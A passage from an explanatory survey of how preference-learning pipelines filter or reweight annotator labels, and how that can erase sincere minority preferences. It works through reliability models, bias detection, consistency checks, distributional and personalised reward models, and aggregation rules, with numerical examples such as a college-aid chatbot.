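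The lowest reliability scores on MultiPref are uncertain too. The average score was 0.65, and the researchers found that most annotators below 0.4 had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. A developer who dismissed these annotators would often be acting on too little data.

### Looking for cognitive biases

An error that most annotators share is invisible to every method so far, because all of them judge a label by comparing it with other labels or with a model trained on them. Horter and colleagues bring in outside knowledge. They ask a language model to estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's choice, and they set the rationality parameter for that comparison to

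β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D))).

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k determines how sharply it falls. For the larger dataset, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, which makes the formula work much like a filter. A choice with a 30% probability of bias has a β of 0.95, while one with a 50% probability has a β of 0.05 and almost no effect on the reward model.

D refers to the answer the annotator chose, not the question. Most people get the Linda problem wrong, so a correct answer to it is an unusually informative label, which a filter on questions would discard. In a test on the smaller dataset, judging the chosen answers led to 54.6% correct answers, while judging only the situations led to 9.4%, about the same as no correction.

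Both datasets consist of questions inspired by psychologists' work on bias. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions about eight biases, and CogBias has about 30,000 cases covering 30 biases, 29 of which the researchers used. For each question, they paired the right answer with the answer that the bias would produce. They created the labels themselves instead of recruiting annotators, marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the right one. They then trained a reward model and then a language model on the result.

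| Correct answers | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | about 41% |
| After training with β fixed at 1 | 1.8% | 9.9% |
| After training with β adjusted for bias | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The improvement over the untrained model was significant on CogBias but not on BRU, which had only 21 test questions. With five biased labels for every correct one, the adjusted model answered 53.5% of the CogBias questions correctly. With equal numbers of biased and correct labels, it answered 82.7% correctly, compared with 47.9% for a fixed β. A test of general truthfulness showed no significant loss.

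These results depend on the judge. On CogBias, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model identified the more biased of two answers 82% of the time. The adjustment raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the model recognised with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four on which its accuracy was below 55%. The method seems mainly to pass on the judge's existing ability to recognise biases. Horter and colleagues compared it with several fixed values of β and with random ones. A model trained on the judge's own choices would be a useful further baseline.

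They also relied on right answers that a developer would not have for ordinary preference data. They used 20 examples with known right answers for each bias to find the biases that the judge tended to score backwards, and they reversed its scores for those biases. They also chose k and θ to separate right answers from biased ones on validation questions. The experiment shows that a good bias detector can protect a reward model from badly biased labels. It doesn't show how often real annotators are biased when they compare chatbot answers, or how often a judge would mistake a sincere preference for a bias.

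That second risk varies with the bias. The Linda question has a correct answer under the rules of probability, whatever anyone wants. BRU also includes the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue with something because of what they have already spent on it. Someone who finishes a dull novel may be committing this fallacy, or may like to know how stories end. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a danger of paternalism when a language model overrules people's explicit choices. They answer that they overrule choices only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational. But the judge has to decide about one person's choice, and that research is about kinds of situation.

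### Removing contradictions

Developers can find some errors without deciding which annotators are reliable. If a person labels the same pair twice under the same conditions and gives opposite answers, at least one of the labels doesn't reflect a stable preference, and developers can remove both without deciding which one was the mistake.

To see how this differs from the corrections above, suppose everyone in the company's two populations labels the pair twice, and the company discards the labels of anyone who contradicts themselves.

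| | Divided population | Careless population |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour X at first | 74% | 74% |
| People whose labels the company discards | 18% | 38% |
| Remaining labels that favour X | 79% | 89% |
| Remaining labels that are wrong | 1% | 11% |
| People who really prefer X | 80% | 100% |

In the divided population, nearly all the errors disappear and the people who prefer Y keep almost exactly their true share. The company didn't have to supply an error rate, and the two populations no longer look alike. Dawid-Skene and RE-PO, by contrast, assume one right answer for each pair, so they would attribute the consistent votes for Y to unreliable annotators.

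The check requires a second round of labelling and loses some honest but uncertain answers. Like any use of repeat labels, it works only if people don't repeat their first answer from memory, and it doesn't remove systematic biases.

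## When does filtering errors remove legitimate minority preferences?

Filtering removes or gives less weight to labels or annotators that seem unreliable. It removes legitimate minority preferences when it treats disagreement with other people as evidence of error, because people with unusual preferences disagree with others much as careless people do. People misjudged this way can lose influence even on questions where they share everyone else's preferences.

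### Overestimating the error rate

Take again the company whose labels favour answer X over answer Y 74% of the time. If a share s of people prefer X and everyone mislabels with probability ε, the share of labels for X is s(1 − ε) + (1 − s)ε. Setting this equal to 0.74 and solving for s gives the corrected share:

s = (0.74 − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

| Assumed error rate (ε) | People who prefer X | People who prefer Y |
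|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 26% |
| 5% | 77% | 23% |
| 10% | 80% | 20% |
| 15% | 84% | 16% |
| 20% | 90% | 10% |
| 26% | 100% | 0% |

Suppose 26% of labels favor Y and the true error rate is 10%, so a fifth of people prefer Y. A developer who assumes a 20% error rate will estimate that group at half its true size, and one who assumes 26%, treating every label for Y as an error, will conclude that nobody prefers Y. Assuming too low a rate does less damage, since even a rate of zero overestimates the group by only six percentage points.

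Published error rates are too vague to prevent this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that a rate between 5% and 20% covers most real annotation noise, but in this example the implied share of people who prefer Y is 23% at the low end of that range and 10% at the high end. *PORT* (2026) puts the share of labelling errors in common preference datasets at 20% to 40%. Cao and colleagues had given the same range for pairs that may be "corrupted or inconsistent", which could include sincere disagreement. With an error rate of 30%, the formula implies that 110% of people prefer X. A developer could tell from that impossible result that the rate is too high for this pair, but would see no such sign with an assumed rate of 20%.

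The formula also assumes that people slip equally often in both directions. Suppose X is the longer answer, and people who prefer Y click on X by mistake 10% of the time because it is longer, while people who prefer X never slip. If X receives 74% of the clicks, then about 71% of people prefer it, because 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.1 is about 0.74. The formula with ε at 10% would still give 80%, shrinking the minority from 29% to 20%. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that errors favouring one label can be treated as symmetric, using the fact that swapping the two answers also swaps the label. This covers a habit of clicking on the left, but not a habit of clicking on the longer answer, because swapping the answers doesn't change which one is longer.

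### Losing influence on other questions

Methods that score each annotator's reliability can do wider harm. Suppose 30% of a dataset's items are contested, meaning that groups of annotators have different stable preferences about them. The same fifth of annotators prefers the less popular answer each time, and every annotator answers by mistake against their own preference 10% of the time. An annotator in that fifth gives the majority's preferred answer on 90% of the uncontested items and, by mistake, on 10% of the contested ones. That is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66% of all items, compared with 90% for everyone else.

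If every item had one right answer and annotators made errors independently, the best way to combine their votes would be to weight each person by the log-odds of being right:

weight = ln(a / (1 − a)),

where a is the person's accuracy. A method that takes the majority's answer as right gives the minority annotator a weight of ln(0.66/0.34), or 0.66, and the others a weight of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. The minority annotator's vote is worth about 30% of anyone else's on every item, including the 70% on which they want the same things and are just as careful.

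This can reverse a clear result. Suppose three minority annotators choose X on an uncontested item, one majority annotator chooses Y, and all four make mistakes equally often. X then has a 99% probability of being right, but the three votes for X have a combined weight of 1.99, so the single vote for Y outweighs them.

The penalty depends on how much of the dataset is contested:

| Contested items | Minority annotator matches the majority's answer | Weight compared with others |
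|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 100% |
| 10% | 82% | 69% |
| 20% | 74% | 48% |
| 30% | 66% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |

Above 50%, the weight becomes negative, so the method counts the person's vote as evidence for the other answer.

A developer might instead dismiss every annotator who matches the majority on fewer than 70% of items. This removes the entire minority and makes the data look better, because the chance that two random annotators agree rises from 76% to 82%. But the rule may keep people who aren't reading the items. If the majority answers "safe" on 70% of items, someone who clicks "safe" every time matches the majority often enough to stay.

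### Which annotators do filters remove?

Real spammers do often behave this way. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested common filters on datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified the spammers. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable, because researchers usually discard spammers' answers. One was DICES-350, from a study of AI safety in which 123 people labelled the same 350 items, and 19 of those people were spammers. In the other, 207 online workers answered 16 questions about their experience of such work, and 40 of the workers were spammers.

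The researchers compared three ways of scoring annotators. One averages each person's agreement with every other person. CrowdTruth also uses agreement, but penalises people less for disagreeing on ambiguous items. MACE assumes that a person either gives the correct answer or spams, and estimates how often they do each. The researchers then removed the lowest-scoring annotators, a few at a time.

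On DICES-350, MACE and average agreement classified people most accurately when they removed only the bottom 2% to 4%. On the workers' survey, no method did better than removing nobody. Once a filter removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average labels moved further from those of the genuine annotators. The filters, especially CrowdTruth, also tended to reduce the variety of opinions in the data.

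Most spammers had label patterns much like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly, but most of the filters were better at catching people who answered at random. The 5% limit is a rough guide because it is based on only two datasets. Some of the people listed as spammers may also have been honest, since honest people sometimes fail attention checks.

Ghafouri and colleagues filtered annotators by consistency, which sounds safer because it doesn't compare people with each other. They report that removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the set of harm ratings, flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests and shifts the average rating by 13.2 points out of 100. Their appendix supports a smaller effect. They repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a request as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing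 from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts, or about 11%, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% seems to add the two counts, though only the first comes from removing inconsistent annotators. Removing a random half would probably have flipped some close verdicts too, but they don't report that comparison.

The more consistent half gave harsher ratings, and the gap between the two halves is 13.2 points. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that much. The filter would still clearly favour the harsher raters, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the consistency score measures.

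To calculate the score, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A high ratio could mean that the person was answering erratically, or that they thought some privacy requests were dangerous and others harmless. Someone who rated every privacy request at 90 would look perfectly consistent. The filter may therefore remove people who judge case by case, and those people may be more permissive for good reasons.

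The researchers found almost no link between the score and race, sex, age, education, income, politics or religion. This is some evidence that the filter doesn't disproportionately exclude a particular demographic group. But it may still favor some opinions over others, since the people it removed were more permissive on average, whatever their background.

### Removing the disagreement itself

Developers can also remove contested items, or the dissenting labels on them. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes both practices in unusual detail. Three annotators first scored each answer from 1 to 5. If their scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored it, and the researchers kept only the three scores that agreed most. The company that supplied the annotators also removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with others. The researchers then dropped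 the answers on which scores still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the samples. In total, they and the company excluded roughly half of all annotations.

Suppose 80% of people would give an answer 5 points, 20% would give it 1 point, and nobody makes a mistake. Under the rule of three, whenever the first three people disagree, two more people score the answer, and at least three of the five must then share a score. The rule keeps three identical scores, so the final data always looks unanimous. The recorded score is 1 only if most of five people would have given that score, which happens 6% of the time, so the minority's share falls from 20% of people to 6% of the data. Nobody reading the final scores could tell that people had disagreed. Differences of two points or less survive because they don't trigger the rule.

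Wang and colleagues used this procedure because agreement on helpfulness was poor at first, with a kappa of 0.47, and they worried that noisy scores would confuse the model. Kappa rose to 0.71 after they clarified the guidelines and removed labels, and to 0.79 after the final step. They acknowledge that some of the differences could reflect individual preferences, and they chose the two-point limit as a compromise. Their reward model scored 92% on RewardBench, the highest result at the time. But RewardBench measures how often a model gives a higher score to the answer labeled as better, so it can't show whether the model has lost a minority's preferences.

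Some researchers discard items that raters disagree about because the task is subjective. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) had people rate explanations of a program's decisions and dropped every explanation whose ratings had a standard deviation above 1.25. Four ratings of 5 and one of 1 have a standard deviation of at least 1.6, so a single strong objection among five raters would exclude an explanation. This filter is reasonable if a study needs clear cases, but a program trained on the remaining data will have few examples of explanations whose quality people dispute.

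Keeping contested items doesn't preserve minority preferences if the developer then combines each item's labels into one. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined labels after restoring the excluded HelpSteer2 data. The model's scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points on pairs where annotators agreed, and by almost as much, 1.34 points, on pairs where annotators had significant preferences in both directions.

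### Who gets outvoted?

A majority vote can override a group's judgments even when nobody filters the data. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, studied ratings of offensive text, where the group a text targets may be a small part of the annotator pool. Their data had five annotators per text. If a group makes up 10% of the pool and annotators are assigned at random, 59% of texts will have no annotator from that group, and fewer than 1% will have a majority from it.

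The researchers trained a model to predict each person's rating on a scale from 0 to 4. Its average error was 0.88 when it used only the text, and 0.69 when it also used the person's demographic details and answers to a survey about their online experiences. Random slips would not depend on who the person was, so at least part of the disagreement was systematic. The survey answers alone helped as much as the demographic details, so the relevant groups aren't only demographic.

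They also cite a 2021 study by Prabhakaran and colleagues, which found that combined labels matched the opinions of White annotators better than those of Black annotators, who are underrepresented in typical pools. In other work they cite, people were less likely to call a text in African-American English offensive if they knew it was in that dialect. This suggests that some of the original labels were made without relevant information, so by the factual standard the majority may have been mistaken. Filtering out Black annotators for disagreeing with those labels would remove some of the people best placed to correct them.

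Members of a targeted group can also misread a text, and they don't all agree. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein argue that the group's opinion should carry special weight, partly because its members usually know more and partly because they suffer the harm. Researchers can test the first reason, which is about accuracy. The second is a moral claim about whose preferences should count, so researchers can't settle it with an error model.

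### How a minority became noise

Two versions of the RE-PO paper show how easily this moral question can disappear. The first, which Cao and colleagues released in September 2025, acknowledged that people hold different values but treated the resulting disagreement as noise, aiming to learn an "underlying collective preference". That approach is open to challenge, but readers could at least see that the method would override some sincere preferences.

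In the version published in 2026, Cao and colleagues instead attribute label noise to annotators' errors, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and hostile or low-effort feedback. The method is essentially the same and still can't distinguish carelessness from a different preference. On MultiPref, it rated most of the 227 annotators as highly reliable but gave a minority much lower scores, even when the initial reliability estimate for everyone was 99%. Cao and colleagues call these annotators noisy and describe them as systematically inconsistent with the model's developing preferences, but that description would also fit someone who reliably prefers short answers.

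### The case for filtering

Some labels are plainly wrong. In one example from Cao and colleagues, the prompt asked for the topic of a text about a South Korean film, as a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. One answer gave the right number with a short explanation. The other also began with the right number, but then invented a series of further problems and got several of them wrong. The dataset marked the rambling answer as better, and RE-PO gave that label a 3.7% chance of being correct. It is hard to see what legitimate preference the method overrode. Such labels can also hurt the trained model. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ten percentage points of extra noise could lower a model's win rate by tens of points.

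Keeping every label can also make errors look like a minority's preferences. In the company's careless population, a developer who took the labels at face value would try to serve a minority that seems to make up a quarter of the population but doesn't exist.

This argument is stronger for rarer preferences. If a share m of people prefer Y and everyone mislabels their preference with probability ε, sincere labels for Y make up m(1 − ε) of the data and mistaken ones make up (1 − m)ε. The sincere labels outnumber the mistaken ones only if m is larger than ε. The table is based on a 10% error rate and independent errors.

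| People who prefer Y | Chance that one label for Y is sincere | Chance that Y is sincere if the person chooses it twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 45% |
| 3% | 22% | 71% |
| 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% | 95% |

If 3% of people prefer answer Y and each person gives only one label, a developer who deletes every vote for Y will remove all the sincere votes along with the mistakes, which make up 78% of the total. Asking the people who chose Y a second time helps distinguish sincere votes from mistakes, because most of those who choose Y again do prefer it.

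Repeating the question doesn't expose false beliefs, such as the mistake about the Sieve of Eratosthenes. The developer should check the fact and remove the wrong labels, whether they come from a minority or the majority. Keeping them for the sake of diversity would help nobody, including the annotator, who presumably wanted the right algorithm.

### When is filtering safe?

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) suggests looking first at the kind of task. If annotators are counting the words in a document, disagreement means someone has made a mistake. If they are describing an ambiguous image, clear guidelines will settle many disagreements but not all. If they are identifying sexist or political language, they must draw on their own beliefs and experience, and their disagreement is part of what the researcher should record. The paper adds that annotators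 make careless errors even on the most subjective tasks.

They also warn against forcing people to agree. In one study, researchers wrote such strict rules for classifying violence on television that annotators agreed closely, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would group those shows together, so the rules had increased agreement but made the labels a worse measure of what people think.

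Sorting tasks this way helps, but a single comparison of chatbot answers often mixes all three kinds. One answer may contain a false date, use a clearer layout and take a political position that some annotators dislike. A developer can safely remove a label that depended on the false date, but needs to know the annotator's reason to identify such a label.

The grounds for removing a label therefore matter more than the type of task:

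| Ground for removal | Careless answers | Stable minority preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Fails a question with a checkable answer | Catches many | Keeps them, if the question is equally clear to everyone |
| Gives opposite answers to the same question | Catches random ones, misses fixed ones | Keeps them, apart from slips |
| Gives almost the same answer to everything | Catches fixed ones | Usually keeps them |
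| Disagrees with other annotators | Catches random ones, may miss fixed ones | Removes them |
| Labels an item that divides annotators | Catches some | Removes them along with the majority's |

*XPASS-Vis* (2026) combined several of the safer checks in a study of which images people find attractive. It excluded 16 of 145 annotators because their repeated ratings of the same image varied unusually widely or because they gave nearly the same rating to everything. It also deleted individual responses that came too quickly. Someone who reliably loves images that everybody else dislikes would pass all of these checks, but someone who finds nearly every image mediocre might not.

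A check that ignores people's opinions can still change a minority's share if the two sides fail it at different rates. Suppose 20% of people prefer Y and the rest prefer X. If an attention check uses difficult English, and 30% of those who prefer Y fail it compared with 10% of those who prefer X, removing everyone who fails cuts Y's share to about 16%. A developer can detect this by comparing the two sides' failure rates, and can correct it by using a fairer check or by giving more weight to the remaining people on the side that lost more.

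Filtering is most dangerous when items are contested, each person labels an item only once, and the only evidence against a label is that other people disagree with it. Without outside evidence, the developer can't know how many of the removed labels were sincere.

A developer who has removed annotators for disagreeing can test that decision by asking a sample of them to relabel some items a few weeks later. In the example with 30% contested items, the minority annotators would repeat their answers 82% of the time, the same as everyone else. Annotators who answered at random would repeat them only about half the time on two-way choices, and those who always click the same button are easy to spot. If the removed annotators are as consistent as the rest and vary their answers, the developer should restore their labels, except where a checkable fact shows they were wrong.

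## What can be learned in place of a single corrected preference?

A developer who keeps sincere minority labels still has to decide how a model should learn from them. A standard reward model gives each answer one score, which hides any disagreement about it. Other models also learn how widely opinions vary, or which people hold which preferences. The developer then has to choose whether the AI should give people different answers, compromise, protect the worst-off group, or ask the user. Most of these models will learn a systematic mistake as readily as a value.

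Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of the students who rate its answers are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A minority badly need to know about it. Suppose students value the two possible answers as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1.

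| Students | Share | Answer mentions the grant | Answer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Low-income | 20% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average | | 0.82 | 0.74 |

If no student made a mistake, they would vote 80 to 20 for leaving the grant out, although mentioning it is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a learner that doesn't know who made each comparison can't always tell which answer is better on average, even with unlimited comparisons.

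### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't available to the reward model. An annotator's income is one example, and irrationality is another. Their method, distributional preference learning (DPL), gives each answer a range of scores. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

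P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

A learner can infer an answer's spread from how often it beats different opponents. Suppose one opponent has a mean of 0, a weaker one has a mean of −1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. An answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 beats the stronger opponent 76% of the time and the weaker one 92%. A more divisive answer, with a mean of 2.24 and a standard deviation of 3, also beats the stronger opponent 76% of the time but beats the weaker one only 85%.

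The researchers tested DPL on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They scored each answer cautiously, by the bottom 1% of its range of estimated scores. On prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The best version of DPL did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only two percentage points lower. Cautious scoring could also help the low-income students, since an answer that leaves out the grant is very bad for a fifth of the population.

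Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on real disagreements between annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. A standard model trained on every annotator's label, instead of the majority's, was still about as decisive on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs they agreed on. They then trained distributional models that also used the strength of each preference. On MultiPref, for example, a difference of less than 0.5 between two scores counted as a tie, and a difference of 1.5 or more counted as a significant preference.

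They used AUROC to measure how well each model identified divisive pairs. AUROC is the probability that the model rates a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| DPL, mean and spread | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Zhang and colleagues, mean and spread | 0.62 | 0.58 |
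| Zhang and colleagues, share giving each score from 1 to 5 | not tested | 0.65 |

The best distributional model on each dataset beat the Bradley-Terry models by about 0.16 AUROC. On MultiPref, a larger public reward model reached 0.49, which narrows the gain there to 0.12. A model with an AUROC of 0.65 still puts the two pairs in the wrong order 35% of the time, so it is more useful for choosing which pairs to examine than for settling individual cases.

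A spread also doesn't show why people disagree. The company whose labels favour answer X 74% of the time would infer a mean gap of 0.64 times the combined spread, whether people had different preferences or labelled carelessly.

Asking the user what they want is one reasonable response to a divisive request, but common evaluations discourage it. Zhang and colleagues used their model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI model judges chatbots' answers. Eight of the prompts were unclear. A chatbot asked for clarification on six of these, and the judge preferred a different answer on five of the six.

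### Learning who wants what

A spread can reveal that students disagree about the grant, but not which students need it. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer each person's preferences from a few of their comparisons. Their method, VPL, uses one network to turn those comparisons into a probability distribution over z, a short list of numbers describing the person. A reward model then scores answers for someone with that description. Training maximises

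average of log P(label | answers, z) − KL(q(z | labels) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards predicting the person's choices. The second is a penalty that grows as the inferred distribution q moves away from p, the distribution assumed before seeing any labels.

A simplified version with two student types shows why VPL needs several labels per person. Suppose low-income students choose answers about financial aid 90% of the time and high-income students choose them 30% of the time. A new student has a 20% chance of being low-income. That probability rises to 43% after they choose the answer about aid once, 69% after they choose it twice, and 87% after three times. The chatbot could then mention the grant to that student without mentioning it to everyone.

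Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users because they had too little data from real people with different preferences. In one test, some users chose the more helpful answer and others the more honest one. Given two to eight of a user's comparisons, VPL correctly predicted 75% of that user's other choices, compared with 50% for a standard reward model. With four types of user, the figures were 61% and 53%. The researchers had removed the pairs on which all users agreed, so VPL's advantage would be smaller on ordinary data. In a robot simulation, choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed.

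In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026) train a model to summarise each user instead. Users might find a written summary easier to check and correct than a list of numbers.

Personalisation suits choices such as where a robot puts someone's dishes. But in UW News' *New AI training method lets systems better adjust to users’ values* (2024), Natasha Jaques, one of VPL's senior authors, said that "you might not want to personalize every type of information". If a student mistakes the Pell Grant for a loan and so avoids answers about it, a personalised chatbot might stop mentioning it, and the student would be less likely to discover the mistake.

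### Choosing one answer for everyone

Some decisions can't be personalised, such as whether to remove a comment from a public forum. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) trains a model to predict each annotator's judgement, then lets the developer decide how many jury seats each group gets. The program draws many juries with that composition and takes the median of their average predicted judgements. If jurors voted on whether to mention the grant, and everyone followed their own group's preference, giving low-income students two of ten seats would produce 20% support, and giving them six would produce 60%. The method makes the developer's choice of whom to count visible, but it doesn't show which choice is right.

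Xu, Santosh and Plank suggest that a system that has to make one decision could record the dissenting views alongside it, as courts do. They also mention MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method that optimises for the worst-served group. If J_g(π) is the average reward that group g gets from policy π, the rule is to

choose π to maximise the smallest J_g(π).

In the college example, the worst-off group gets 0.8 if the chatbot mentions the grant and 0.1 if it doesn't, so under the rule the chatbot mentions it. Now suppose another 1% of students wrongly believe the grant is a scam, and value the answer at 0 if it mentions the grant and 0.5 if it doesn't. The worst-off group then gets 0 if the chatbot mentions the grant and still gets 0.1 if it doesn't, so the mistaken belief of 1% of students makes the chatbot leave the grant out for everyone.

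The rule also needs information that comparisons don't provide. Adding 1 to both of the low-income students' scores wouldn't change their predicted choices. But without the students who fear a scam, it would reverse the decision, because the lowest group score would become 0.8 if the chatbot mentioned the grant and 0.9 if it didn't. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that only a weighted sum of people's rewards, plus an optional constant, is guaranteed to give the same best policy for every set of rewards consistent with the comparisons. A developer could avoid the problem of added constants by comparing how much each group loses relative to its own favourite answer, but those losses would still need a common scale.

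### How much can averaging lose?

Even a developer who only wants the best average result may not get it from comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person has their own rewards between 0 and 1 and chooses by the noisy-choice formula with the same β. At β = 10, high-income students would choose the answer that mentions the grant 27% of the time, and low-income students would almost always choose it. That answer would get 42% of the votes overall, so RLHF would favour leaving the grant out. The average reward would then be 0.74, while mentioning the grant would give 0.82, which is 1.11 times as high.

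A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take for any population, given unlimited data. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10, so at β = 10 some population would get only a fifth of the average reward it could have had. Nash learning achieves this bound by looking for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in a majority of comparisons. RLHF's distortion is at least about β, which is roughly twice the bound for large β. If the developer also limits how far the model can move from its starting point, as developers usually do, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. But these are worst cases, and Nash learning would do no better than RLHF in the college example, because most votes still favour leaving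 the grant out.

The bound falls towards 1, meaning no loss, as β approaches zero. Careless choices can therefore help the group decision, because people slip less often when they care more. At β = 3, the answer that mentions the grant would get 52% of the votes and win. If the developer corrected every slip, that answer would get only 20%. This benefit depends on people's errors following the noisy-choice formula, and at low β the developer needs many more labels to measure the votes accurately.

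If each person answered the same comparison several times independently, a developer could also learn how strongly they felt. Gölz and colleagues note that with enough such answers, the developer could recover each person's rewards, apart from an added constant, and choose the response with the highest average reward.

### Learning people's mistakes along with their values

Models of individual annotators can treat everyone as right, which seems to avoid having to decide who is wrong. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such models, describes a family that represents each annotator by a list of numbers and is trained to predict each person's labels. Training rewards these models equally for predicting a bad habit and a sincere preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether an annotator has stable preferences before personalising a reward model.

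Random carelessness is the less serious problem. When Poddar and colleagues reversed a random 25% of the labels that VPL used to identify each user, VPL still did better than a standard reward model, and using more labels per user helped. With 50% reversed, VPL did no better than the standard model. However, they reversed labels only after training, and never trained VPL on labels with random errors.

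With few labels, random carelessness can still do harm. If a low-income student clicks at random on two questions about financial aid, there is a 25% chance that they reject the answer about aid both times. If they do, then under the assumptions of the two-type example, the chatbot would estimate a 0.5% probability that they are low-income and would have little reason to mention the grant.

Systematic carelessness is harder to deal with, and more labels make it worse. If an annotator skims the answers and always picks the longer one, a model can easily learn this pattern and would keep giving them long answers. If the annotator always clicks on the left, the choices would look random to a reward model that isn't given the answers' positions on the screen. The model can therefore learn a habit only if it is related to the content of the answers, whether or not the annotator would endorse it.

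### Estimating slips and group differences together

The reliability model that Huang and colleagues use has the opposite weakness, since it can identify careless annotators but assumes that everyone has the same preferences. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates carelessness and group preferences together. Its model assumes that each group has one true label for each item. An annotator gives their group's label with probability θ, which measures their competence, and otherwise answers according to a personal pattern, such as always picking the same label. An annotator who disagrees with the majority can therefore still get a high competence score by agreeing with their own group.

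Ivey and colleagues first tested this on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels for each of 500 items. NUTMEG's estimates of the annotators' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which assumes one right answer for everyone. As the groups disagreed on more items, the older methods got more of the minority's labels wrong, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them.

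Smaller groups require more labels per item. When 10% of labels were careless and the groups disagreed on 20% of items, NUTMEG recovered the labels of a group making up 30% of annotators with 92% accuracy from five labels per item. For a group making up 10% of annotators, it needed more than 15. Five labels per item include an average of 1.5 from the 30% group, while it takes 15 to include as many from the 10% group. A developer could save money by recruiting more people from the smaller group instead of collecting more labels from everyone.

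NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement between groups when they agreed on nearly everything, probably because a single careless label can look like a group preference. Suppose one minority annotator labels an item Y, everyone else labels it X, and annotators answer at random 10% of the time. NUTMEG initially treats X and Y as equally likely to be the minority's true label, so this one label raises the probability of Y to 95%. If the groups disagree on only 3% of items, the probability should be 37%.

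On real data, Ivey and colleagues used NUTMEG to clean labels before training models to predict how different demographic groups would rate texts. This improved predictions about politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. They suggest that opinions on offensiveness didn't vary systematically between those groups. NUTMEG would still classify someone who consistently disagrees with the rest of their group as careless, just as older methods do with a minority in the whole population.

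The developer also has to know which group each annotator belongs to. When that information is missing, Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping people by how they label, but they have not tested this with NUTMEG. Such groups might reflect shared mistakes as well as shared values. If most low-income annotators thought the Pell Grant was a loan, NUTMEG would treat labels based on that belief as the group's true labels and give low competence scores to the few who knew it was a grant.
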